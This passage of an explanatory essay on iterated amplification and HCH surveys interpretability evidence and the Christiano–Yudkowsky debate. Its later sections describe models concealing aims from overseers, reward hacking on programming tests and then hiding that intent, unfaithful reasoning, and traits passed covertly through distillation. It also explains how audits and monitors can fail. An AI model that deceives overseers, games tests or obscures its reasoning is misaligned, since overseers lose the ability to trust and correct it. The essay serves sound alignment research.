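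If the learner's capability is limited, extra rounds eventually stop adding levels. H working with A_n may still give better answers than A_n alone, but the next model doesn't learn the improvement, much as AlphaGo Zero's network never played as well alone as it did with search. The trained model can't exceed what its network can compute, and the same limit applies to HCH^P. Developers could still use some amplification after training by letting the model write out its reasoning or call copies of itself on hard questions. The whole system could then match deeper trees than the network can in one pass, but answering would again take more time and computation.

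## Whether the trained agent must contain a tree

A network far too small to hold a tree of a billion people may still give many of the tree's answers. It could do so by going through some of the same steps or by a quite different method. The statement that a model "approximates HCH" leaves this open, because it can mean three things:

- The model gives the tree's answers on the training questions.
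- The model gives the tree's answers on every possible question.
- The model reaches its answers through the tree's intermediate steps, so that something inside it corresponds to each subquestion and subanswer.

The permutation puzzle shows how an agent could match a tree on every training question but differ from it on others. Suppose that A_4 finds every power up to 63 correctly, so it matches HCH_4 on all the training questions. If someone then asks for a 100th power, HCH_4 returns "?" because H's method needs five levels for it. The network might also return "?", or it might name the right item or a wrong one. Its accuracy on powers up to 63 also doesn't show how it finds them.

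### What the proof needs

In the inductive proof, H sees only the text of the answers. If any other device replaced the model and returned the same text, H would act the same way and the proof would still hold.

The proof therefore requires the agent to match the tree's answers only on the questions that arise, and it doesn't require the intermediate steps to match. These questions go beyond the training examples, because users ask new ones, but they are far fewer than all possible questions.

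Christiano and colleagues describe the tree as "discarded as an artifact of training". They think it is important that the model can treat a problem "holistically", unlike networks whose designers build recursion into the architecture. People can often divide an interesting problem into easier parts, but solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering the whole. Even on the five puzzles, running H's rules directly as a recursive program would not be efficient.

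Alex Zhu's FAQ on Christiano's research agenda tells readers to picture a "corrigible" assistant, roughly one that lets people correct it, in each box of the tree instead of a human. It adds that no single agent in the process ever thinks like a tree of such assistants. The trained agents are general learners, free to reason in any way that works. The process most resembles HCH during amplification, when copies of the agent divide a task among themselves.

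### Other ways to the same answers

The extreme case is a lookup table that stores HCH_n's answer to every question up to some length. It matches the tree on all of those questions without splitting any of them into subquestions.

The table has entries for both σ⁶(x) and σ¹³(x), but answering a question uses only that question's entry. Changing the entry for σ⁶(x) would not change the table's answer for σ¹³(x).

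In the tree, altering a subanswer would change the final answer. Suppose σ sends item 3 to 8, 8 to 1, 1 to 9, 9 to 5, and 5 back to 3. To find σ¹³(3), H asks where 3 is after six steps and gets 8, asks where 8 is after six steps and gets 1, then takes one more step to 9. If someone changed the first answer from 8 to 5, H would continue from 5, get 3, and end up at 8 instead of 9.

This suggests testing whether a system shares a step with the tree by changing the result it holds for that step. The system shares the step if its final answer then changes in the same way H's would.

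A network could also find powers by using cycles, without ever halving a power. The five items above form a cycle, so the network can start from 3, follow σ until it returns to 3, and count five steps. Since 13 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 3, it then takes three steps from 3 and arrives at 9. With 64 items, no cycle is longer than 64, so the same method works for the 100th or the millionth power if the network can read such numbers.

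In another example, finding shortest paths, H asks for the first point on the way from x to y, but a network could spread outward from x. It writes 1 on every point that x links to, then 2 on every unmarked point that those link to, and so on until it marks y. This gives the same distance, but it visits many points that aren't on the way to y and never works out which point comes first. It also works when x and y are the same point, in which case Christiano and colleagues define the distance as the length of the shortest loop through that point.

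Training on final answers can't favour H's method over one of these if both give the same answers, and it may not even reveal which method H used. The H who halves powers and the H who builds a chain two steps at a time end up producing the same question-answer pairs, so a new network trained on either set would learn the same thing. A network that keeps its weights from round to round might retain traces of the order in which it learned the powers, but the final data would contain no record of that order.

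The design of the 2018 network also makes it unlikely to contain a full copy of H's tree. The six layers that process the facts don't receive the question, so they can't split it. They can only compute results that would help with many questions, such as where each item goes after two, four or eight steps. Only three layers and a small component that writes out the answer work on the question itself. Christiano and colleagues measured only the answers, so their results don't show which method the networks learned.

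### Predicting a molecule's properties

In an exchange with Christiano, a commenter argued that IDA works only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task itself. An example from the exchange seems to break this condition. Predicting a molecule's properties may be easier than simulating its quantum mechanics, and if H doesn't know quantum mechanics, the tree has to discover it first.

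Christiano answered that the model doesn't have to do quantum mechanics to make the prediction. IDA is supposed to find whatever structure allows the model to predict. The full tree, which may use an exorbitant amount of computation, would solve the problem easily, but many of its branches get stuck when distillation is applied between levels. In some cases, he expected the model to learn an opaque rule that happens to predict well, and such a rule would need its own safety argument.

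The commenter then asked why H shouldn't train a separate model on measurements of real molecules and consult it in the next round. Christiano said things might end up that way, though he thought there were more natural ways to combine the two. He also thought amplification probably has to be able to reproduce or check most of the work the model does implicitly, because otherwise H can't oversee it. On this view, some tree should be able to check what the model does, even if the model itself doesn't follow one.

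### Why a compact network may need intermediate results

A lookup table can avoid computing intermediate results, but only by being enormous. A network that answers correctly for new permutations has to compute the answer from the facts. σ¹³(x) depends on where x goes first, where that item goes next, and so on. The network can't determine that the link from x₁₂ matters unless it has found x₁₂ or done equivalent work for every item.

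This argument doesn't determine which intermediate results the network computes. If the network has prepared jumps of eight, four and one, it can compute x₈, then x₁₂, then x₁₃, without computing x₆, which H always asks for.

IDA adds another reason to expect some overlap, because it trains the same network on the subquestions. A network that can already find sixth powers would need fewer weights if it reused the same machinery to find 13th powers. But in an ordinary transformer, each layer runs only once per pass. If the layers that find a sixth power have already run, they can't run again on the result, so the network needs a second copy of them in later layers.

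Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that this is a real obstacle. They built an artificial collection of facts and asked two-hop questions, which join two facts through an intermediate entity. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas", for example, the intermediate entity is Texas. In the hardest questions, the intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example. A standard transformer and two models that run their layers repeatedly each answered almost none of these correctly.

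Zhang and Chen then designed a family of looped models called Baton. After the first run through the layers, Baton converts the intermediate entity into the form of an input word and passes it to the second run, much as H passes one helper's answer to the next. The second run can then look up the next fact as if someone had asked for it directly. When Zhang and Chen trained the models to predict only the answer, as IDA's distillation does, two of Baton's three variants answered the hard questions almost perfectly. When they trained Baton to predict every word, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts. A model can therefore recall the answers to both subquestions and still fail to combine them.

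### How to tell whether a network uses a step

Researchers look for intermediate steps in a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and position. One tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read specific information from the activations. If a probe can find "Texas" in the activations of a model answering the question about Dallas, the information is present, but the model may not be using it, just as the lookup table doesn't use its entry for σ⁶(x) when answering a question about σ¹³(x).

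To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a study of questions that join several facts, the model first answers the original question. It then answers again after the researchers add random noise to the numbers that represent the question's subject. In a third run, the model gets the original question, but the researchers replace the activation at one position i and one layer l with the one from the noisy run. If o is the correct answer, the effect of that activation is

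IE(i, l) = P_clean(o) − P_patch(o)

where P_clean is the probability the model gives to o in the first run and P_patch the probability in the third. A large difference means that the model relied on that activation.

### Finding a path through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) gave a small transformer a list of the links in a tree of 16 points and asked for the path from the root to a given end point. The network writes the path one point at a time, so at each fork it has to choose the right branch in a single pass through its six layers. After training on 150,000 trees, it found the whole path in 99.7% of new ones.

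A person might split this question from the root down, asking for each branch whether the goal lies below it. The network instead learned to start at the goal and climb towards the root, one level per layer. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this direction is easier because each point has only one parent but may have several children, so climbing requires no choices.

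To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each layer's attention output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the same point lay at the relevant distance above the goal. If the layer contributes only the identity of that point, the swap should not reduce the network's performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its original performance.

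At one level per layer, six layers are too few for longer paths, so the network climbs from several points at once, stores the partial paths at input positions it doesn't otherwise need, and then joins them. When the team replaced these partial paths with ones from another tree, the network's answers didn't change for paths of up to four steps and hardly changed at five, but they changed significantly for longer paths. For long paths, the network also has a fallback of favouring children that have children of their own.

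This network does use intermediate results, and for short paths they form a chain with one level per layer. But it learned these steps without a teacher demonstrating them, because they suited the problem and the network's design.

### A chess network that learned from a tree search

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaGo Zero, is a closer parallel to distillation. Its policy network learned to predict how often a tree search chose each move. If distilling a tree produces a network that contains a tree, this network should show some sign of one.

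In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this network without its search. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of activations for each square of the board. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the second turn of the player who moves first.

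They found that the network represents the third move before playing the first. In one of several tests, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and copied the activations for a single square from that board into a run on the original one. Copying the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move by an average amount equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. Most other squares had much smaller effects.

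They also found a part of the attention mechanism that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18%. This effect was larger than that of removing the other 4,095 connections in the same part together. A probe read the third move from the network with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

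The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found follows a single line of play. A search compares many lines, and they didn't test whether the network does this. They also selected difficult positions where looking ahead should help most. The evidence therefore shows that the student has a counterpart to one branch of the teacher's tree, at least in some positions.

Even if a network carries out the same steps as a tree, it may not give the same answer. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In many puzzles the right move appeared in the middle layers, but the final layers replaced it with a worse one. Using almost the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The network showed the usual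 signs of look-ahead in the failed puzzles too, and its estimate of the winning chances was higher for the right move in 97% of them.

The late layers tended to favor safe moves, while the right move was usually a sacrifice. To test whether this bias caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken it, and the network then solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. The search the network learned to imitate would have put almost all its weight on the right move, so the network gave a different answer from its teacher despite carrying out some of the same steps. Matching a tree's answers doesn't require its steps either, since a lookup table can do so without carrying out any of them.

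### Planning in Sokoban

A network can also learn to plan without a search to imitate. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning. Its recurrent network runs its three layers three times before each move.

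Simple probes could decode, for each square, the direction in which the agent would later push a box off it. Together these directions form a plan. Bush and colleagues observed that the agent built its plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, extending several parts at once. The agent sometimes planned an obvious route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and found a longer one.

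To test whether the plan controls the agent, the team built levels with a short route and a long route. They then added numbers to the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and point towards the long one. When choosing its own path, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. When choosing a path for a box, it picked the long route in 56% to 81% of attempts. Random changes of similar size succeeded at most about a third of the time on average.

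*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the mechanism in the weights of a similar agent. Some of the agent's activations form grids that match the board, and each of these path grids stores moves in a particular direction. One set of weights extends a planned path by a square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Erasing what the 59 path grids had stored from earlier steps lowered the rate at which the agent solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. With the path-extending weights strengthened by a factor of 1.4, the agent, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solved a 40×40 level.

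It is less clear that the agent compares whole plans, as a tree search would. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found no representation of how good each plan is. Its evidence fits both a search and an agent that keeps improving one plan by rules of thumb.

### Joining two facts in a language model

The question about Dallas comes from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. H would naturally split the question by asking which state contains Dallas and then what that state's capital is. The team found that the model internally represents Texas before it answers "Austin". When they replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The Texas step therefore passes the test for a shared step, since H would also answer "Sacramento" if told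 that Dallas was in California.

Models don't always work this way. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gives the example of asking a model who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is. The model may get from Hailey Bieber to Pattie Mallette without the intermediate step of identifying Justin Bieber, perhaps because the two names often appeared together in its training data.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) looked for the intermediate value in a range of two-step tasks, mainly in a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The value was clearly present on some tasks and absent on others, and an intervention experiment supported these findings. Its presence accounted for only about 10% of the variation in accuracy. A model may answer correctly without splitting a question the way H would, even when H's way is the obvious one.

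### What is required and what depends on the task

An agent doesn't need any particular internal structure to match a tree of a given depth, because a lookup table of the tree's answers would match it too. A network that can't store all the answers has to compute them, and if each fact it needs depends on the one before, it has to compute some intermediate results. But no network of realistic size can separately represent every person in a tree of billions in one pass.

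A network is most likely to use the same steps as H when there is only one sensible way to split the problem, as in finding the capital of a state that the question doesn't name. When there are several ways, the network's design also affects which steps it uses. The Sokoban agent's activations form a grid, and it represents its plans on that grid, while the path-finding transformer climbs one level per layer. None of these networks was trained with IDA, so we don't yet know whether training on H's subquestions makes a network more likely to use them as steps.

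IDA would train a model to compare transit systems and also to estimate their maintenance costs, so the model could give such an estimate when asked. Its judgment of a whole design might depend on that estimate, or on how closely the design resembles others that H has preferred. Researchers could find out which by locating the estimate inside the model, raising it, and checking whether the judgment changes as H's would after hearing a higher figure.

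## Whether the tree's alignment carries over to the trained agent

A model that judges transit systems by their resemblance to H's past favourites might agree with H for years, then make a mistake on a design where resemblance is a poor guide. Another model might agree with H over the same years only because agreement kept it in use. During those years both models match the tree on every question, but the second has different aims, and its answers don't show this.

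An aligned assistant tries to do what its user wants, but *Paul's research agenda FAQ* points out that it may still get many details wrong. The argument that IDA produces such assistants is separate from the argument about depth.

### A second induction

The safety argument also proceeds round by round, from three premises:

1. H is trustworthy, and A_0, which does what H would do, is trustworthy too.
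2. If A_n is trustworthy, so is H working with many copies of A_n.
3. If that team is trustworthy, so is the model that developers train on its answers.

It follows that every A_n is trustworthy. This argument is about the agents' aims and has to cover situations that nobody foresaw, whereas the proof about depth dealt only with the text of answers, which developers can compare.

The first premise looks the safest. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky is willing to call Christiano himself reasonably aligned. But people in the tree work under strange conditions, since they have a day at most, read text from copies of themselves and never see the whole problem. The FAQ warns that a "weirdly compelling argument" could make a group of well-meaning agents behave unpredictably. The universal answer that brainwashes its readers would be an extreme case of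 this.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano imagines restricting the messages each person receives to a range small enough that the person can handle all of them sensibly, but rich enough that the tree as a whole can think about anything. He expects further precautions might be necessary, because a team can misbehave on an exotic question even when no member receives an exotic message.

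### Good people running a machine they don't understand

Yudkowsky disputes the second premise by reversing a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. An English speaker in a room follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, and the replies read like those of a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that the room doesn't understand Chinese, since the person inside doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks a system can understand something that none of its parts understands. In the same way, the system's output needn't reflect the wishes of the person inside. If someone asks in Chinese what the room would like to eat, that person has no way to ask for their own favourite dish.

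If good people operate the parts of a Turing machine and nobody sees what it is computing, their goodness doesn't make the machine good. Letting them break the rules doesn't help, because people who don't understand Hessian-free optimization can't tell whether the machine is using it for good or evil. This objection applies to the proofs of how powerful HCH could be, because each H in them carries out a small part of an arbitrary program. The proofs therefore establish the tree's power in the case where its members' good intentions have the least effect.

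A tree can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. In an example from the FAQ, the agents are all trying to help an operator increase YouTube's revenue. One group decides to aim for more views, and another group, which doesn't know why views matter, raises the figure by counting each view three times.

Christiano replies in *Challenges* that he never relied on the idea that a system of aligned parts must be aligned. He thinks trouble comes from "specific optimization pressures". His plan is to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing it, and repeat.

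For example, H might collect a thousand arguments for a transit design and keep the most convincing. No helper wants to mislead anyone, but the selection favours whichever argument best exploits H's blind spots. Yudkowsky describes the same problem on a much larger scale, where the whole tree searches for whatever wins its members' approval and ends up manipulating them. Christiano agrees that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, and that amplification works only if they can become more capable without doing so.

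Hubinger (2020) argues in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that developers may be able to ensure that humans supply all the optimization in the ideal HCH, because it contains only humans and developers control what those humans do. He wants to exclude memetic selection, in which ideas spread through the tree because they are good at spreading. But he acknowledges that the humans might carry out a harmful policy by accident or on purpose.

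Good intentions can become distorted over a hundred layers of delegation between assistants. The FAQ therefore describes the goal as preserving corrigibility, which it treats as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned. A cautious assistant asks when it is unsure what people would approve of, so small distortions may get corrected instead of adding up. Christiano's intuition is that corrigibility is simple enough to learn and that somewhat corrigible agents want to become more corrigible. He would be far more pessimistic about his whole agenda if he were wrong about either.

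### The same answers with different aims

The third premise can fail even if distillation looks perfect. Suppose A_3 gives the team's answers on every training question, but acts differently once the city lets it sign contracts. Its measured error rate is zero, so the bound on accumulated errors is zero too. A_4 learns from correct answers and matches HCH_4. An ordinary mistake gets into the next round's training data, where somebody might notice it, but this fault doesn't appear there. The depth claim could therefore hold in every round while the agents remained unsafe.

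Yudkowsky calls a related difficulty the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose X is solving a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run a program, check its solutions and count its moves, so they can easily train a model to write programs that do X. But the program might also manipulate the computer's memory to emit mobile-phone signals. Checking that a program solves the cube is much easier than checking that no person or optimization process designed it to do anything else.

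Exact imitation would avoid the problem, because a perfect copy of a human would write programs with only the properties the human would give them. Yudkowsky finds this the most interesting part of Christiano's scheme. But he argues that any system able to learn such a copy would already be a superintelligence, so developers would have to trust a dangerous system before the scheme could start.

Comparing predictions with real people may not expose an unfaithful imitator either. Yudkowsky imagines a tree that sends a quadrillion messages, where corrupting a billion of them is enough to corrupt the output. A dishonest predictor can then take just one millionth of its probability away from honest messages. Each honest message from a real human counts against it only by a factor of 0.999999. After a million comparisons, the odds have changed by a factor of

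0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million comparisons, each requiring a day of human thought, or about 19,000 years of work in total. Christiano's best guess is that a cleverer method would need only a constant number of samples for each bad predictor.

Since he doesn't rely on perfect imitation, he will accept models that make mistakes "all over the place", as long as they don't pursue harmful goals. His remedies are meant to check for those goals directly.

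### How the team inspects its student

The team that trains a model is more capable than the model will be. The FAQ compares each round to two steps forward (amplification) and one step back (distillation). The team can use its greater capability to examine the model as well as train it.

However, Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why an overseer's greater ability isn't enough. Suppose a model produces an output y, and its overseer gives it a reward R(y), which estimates the output's true value U(y). If the model can't tell where the estimate is likely to be wrong, it does best by making U(y) high. But the model may know something about how it produced y that the overseer doesn't. A forecast of bus ridership looks the same whether it comes from a real survey or an invented one, so even a clever overseer who sees only the forecast may reward both equally.

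Christiano's proposal, informed oversight, gives the team access to the reasoning behind the output:

1. The model answers questions as usual.
2. For a random sample of answers, the team asks the model to justify what it did, to any level of detail. A second agent that shares the model's weights could help by generating explanations.
3. Training rewards clear justifications and heavily penalises any that seem subversive.

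The FAQ compares this to a tax audit. Let g be what the model gains from an undetected subversive answer, L what it loses if caught, p the share of answers that the team audits, and d the probability that an audit detects subversion. Honesty is the better strategy if

p·d·L > (1 − p·d)·g

If the team audits one answer in 1,000 and detects subversion in 90% of the audits where it is present, the penalty must be over 1,100 times the gain to deter subversion. If audits never detect it, no penalty is large enough. The calculation also assumes that the model acts to increase its reward.

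Nothing guarantees that the justifications describe the model's actual reasoning. The FAQ says honesty should be the easiest way to score well, because false explanations, like a company's falsified financial records, eventually become inconsistent. It also says that generating comprehensible descriptions of arbitrary reasoning is a major open problem.

### Knowing whatever the model knows

A model can hide something from an audit if it knows things that the team doesn't. *Towards formalizing universality* therefore defines a condition called "ascription universality". Roughly, a family of overseers is universal if every computation C is assigned an overseer that is better informed than C. Ideally, the overseer would need only slightly more computing power than C.

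"Better informed" has a precise meaning here. Let E be the expectations of an observer, such as the developers. Let E₁ be the overseer's estimates and E₂ the beliefs that someone could reasonably attribute to the model. The overseer dominates the model if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of estimates,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

This means the developers keep trusting the overseer's estimate even after they learn what the model believes. Suppose the overseer estimates that maintaining a transit system costs $40 million a year, while the model's internal calculations imply $60 million. The developers should still expect about $40 million, because the overseer has already considered whatever led the model to its figure. If the model has a plan to trick the overseer, the developers should also expect the plan to fail.

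Someone can expect a plan to fail without knowing that it will. The definition of universality also depends on the observer, because an overseer that lacks a fact the developers know isn't universal from their point of view.

The condition is demanding because the overseer can't ignore a rule just for being opaque. If such a rule has predicted the properties of molecules well, the overseer must know everything useful that it implies. In a more extreme example, a model simulates a room with two people in it, atom by atom. The overseer has to work out from the atoms what the people are doing, perhaps by searching for hypotheses that connect the atoms to the people's actions.

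Christiano treats whether an idealised HCH would be universal and whether anyone could build a universal version as separate questions. He lists several practical designs, including HCH with tools for inspecting the network, and doubts that any would be universal without further mechanisms. Distillation may widen the gap between the ideal and what can be built. Hubinger observes that the team is always at least as strong as the system the model learned to imitate, but that the model could become stronger than that system by compressing what the system does. The shortcuts that let a small network match a large tree could therefore make the network harder to oversee.

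### Looking for the worst case

An overseer that checks answers during training sees only the cases that come up. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that training a model to behave acceptably guarantees only its average behaviour, and guarantees nothing if the questions change after training. A model that plans internally may also pursue an objective that differs systematically from the one training rewards.

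Christiano's second remedy is to look for situations where the model would do especially badly. If the team can't find any, it might be able to prove that none exist, or understand the network well enough to see why it wouldn't fail.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the search on a small problem. The researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets injured, while people tried to find injuries that it missed. Training on these failures made the classifier more reliable, but people using a software tool could still find a new one in about 26 minutes, up from 13.

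Hubinger describes two ways for the amplified team to check the model. In intermittent oversight, the team examines the model each time the developers update the system that the model is learning to imitate. This may come too late if the model has already begun to conceal its aims. In relaxed adversarial training, the team continually estimates the probability that the model would do something catastrophic, and training lowers that estimate while also improving the imitation. This could steer the model away from deception before it starts. But the model might learn to look safe to the team while its internal workings become harder to understand.

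Since detecting deception directly may be too hard, Hubinger suggests checking for a simpler property that excludes it, which he calls myopia. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, without considering what the answer will cause. A non-myopic model might give H simpler and less useful answers because they make H easier to predict in the next round.

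### Imitation or reward

These remedies change what distillation does. Imitation gets each new agent started, but most of the safety guarantee comes from reinforcement learning, in which the team rewards good answers and penalises subversive reasoning. According to the FAQ, people often mistakenly think Christiano's agenda relies entirely on imitation.

Hubinger compares the ideal results of the two methods:

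| | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What training favours | The answer the team would give | The answer the team rates most highly |
| Ideal result | HCH, a tree of humans | A tree of humans and approval-seeking models |
| Possible advantage | No direct incentive to fool H | Ideas that no human would have had |
| Main danger | Aims that the answers don't reveal | Convincing answers that are wrong |

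Training with reward leads to a version of max-HCH, and a safety guarantee would have to cover every approval-seeker in that tree. The approval-seekers' bad ideas would do the most harm if the flaws took years to appear. Training would lead back to HCH if H scored each answer by how close it was to what H would have said before seeing it, but this would rule out ideas that no human would have had.

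The depth claim and the safety argument therefore favour different training methods. Pure imitation matches HCH_n most closely but checks only the answers. Relying more on the team's ratings makes training better able to penalise bad reasoning, but gives less reason to expect the agent's answers to match those of HCH_n.

Hubinger gives no overall verdict on amplification. He thinks imitation could be practical to train for tasks such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control. Whether amplification's objective is safe depends on whether HCH is, and whether the model pursues that objective depends on the overseer's tools. Its usefulness depends on whether people can split every important task into smaller ones. It would fall short if some tasks need flashes of insight that no tree of people can reproduce.

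A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* considered safe distillation the hardest part of the approach and doubted that it could compete. Using a narrow definition of IDA, they gave a 5% chance that OpenAI could build an aligned agent this way in at most twice the time an unrestricted one would take, and a 30% chance that it could do so in at most ten times the time.

### What a student learns besides the answers

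Experiments since 2025 show that a model can acquire traits from its teacher that no reader would find in the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the responses that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on 10,000 of these. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%.

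Harmful traits spread in the same way. The team used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to about 10% of ordinary open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a result that helps explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has moved a small distance from them, then a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

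IDA could meet this condition if a predictor H′ writes the training answers and developers build H′ and the new model from the same base model. H's checks on the text would then not be enough to keep an unwanted trait out of the new model. Starting the two from different weights might help, though it could also stop useful traits from carrying over. The experiments show that inspecting a teacher's answers can't establish what its student will learn. They don't show that distillation makes an aligned system misaligned, because the teachers already had the trait.

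### Reasoning that the overseer can't read

Distillation also removes text that overseers could inspect. During amplification, H's questions and the helpers' answers are in plain text, but the trained model does whatever remains of that work in its activations. Limits on single-pass reasoning help overseers, because the model may have to write out a plan that needs more than a few steps. But IDA tries to raise those limits, and each success would also allow longer reasoning that overseers can't see.

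Written reasoning isn't fully reliable either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

Penalising a model's bad reasoning can make that reasoning less readable, much as Hubinger feared. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and often wrote openly about doing so. When they trained it to avoid such thoughts, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning its intention. An overseer in IDA that penalises subversive justifications would apply the same kind of pressure, so the overseer would need evidence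 about the model's reasoning that training doesn't teach the model to control.
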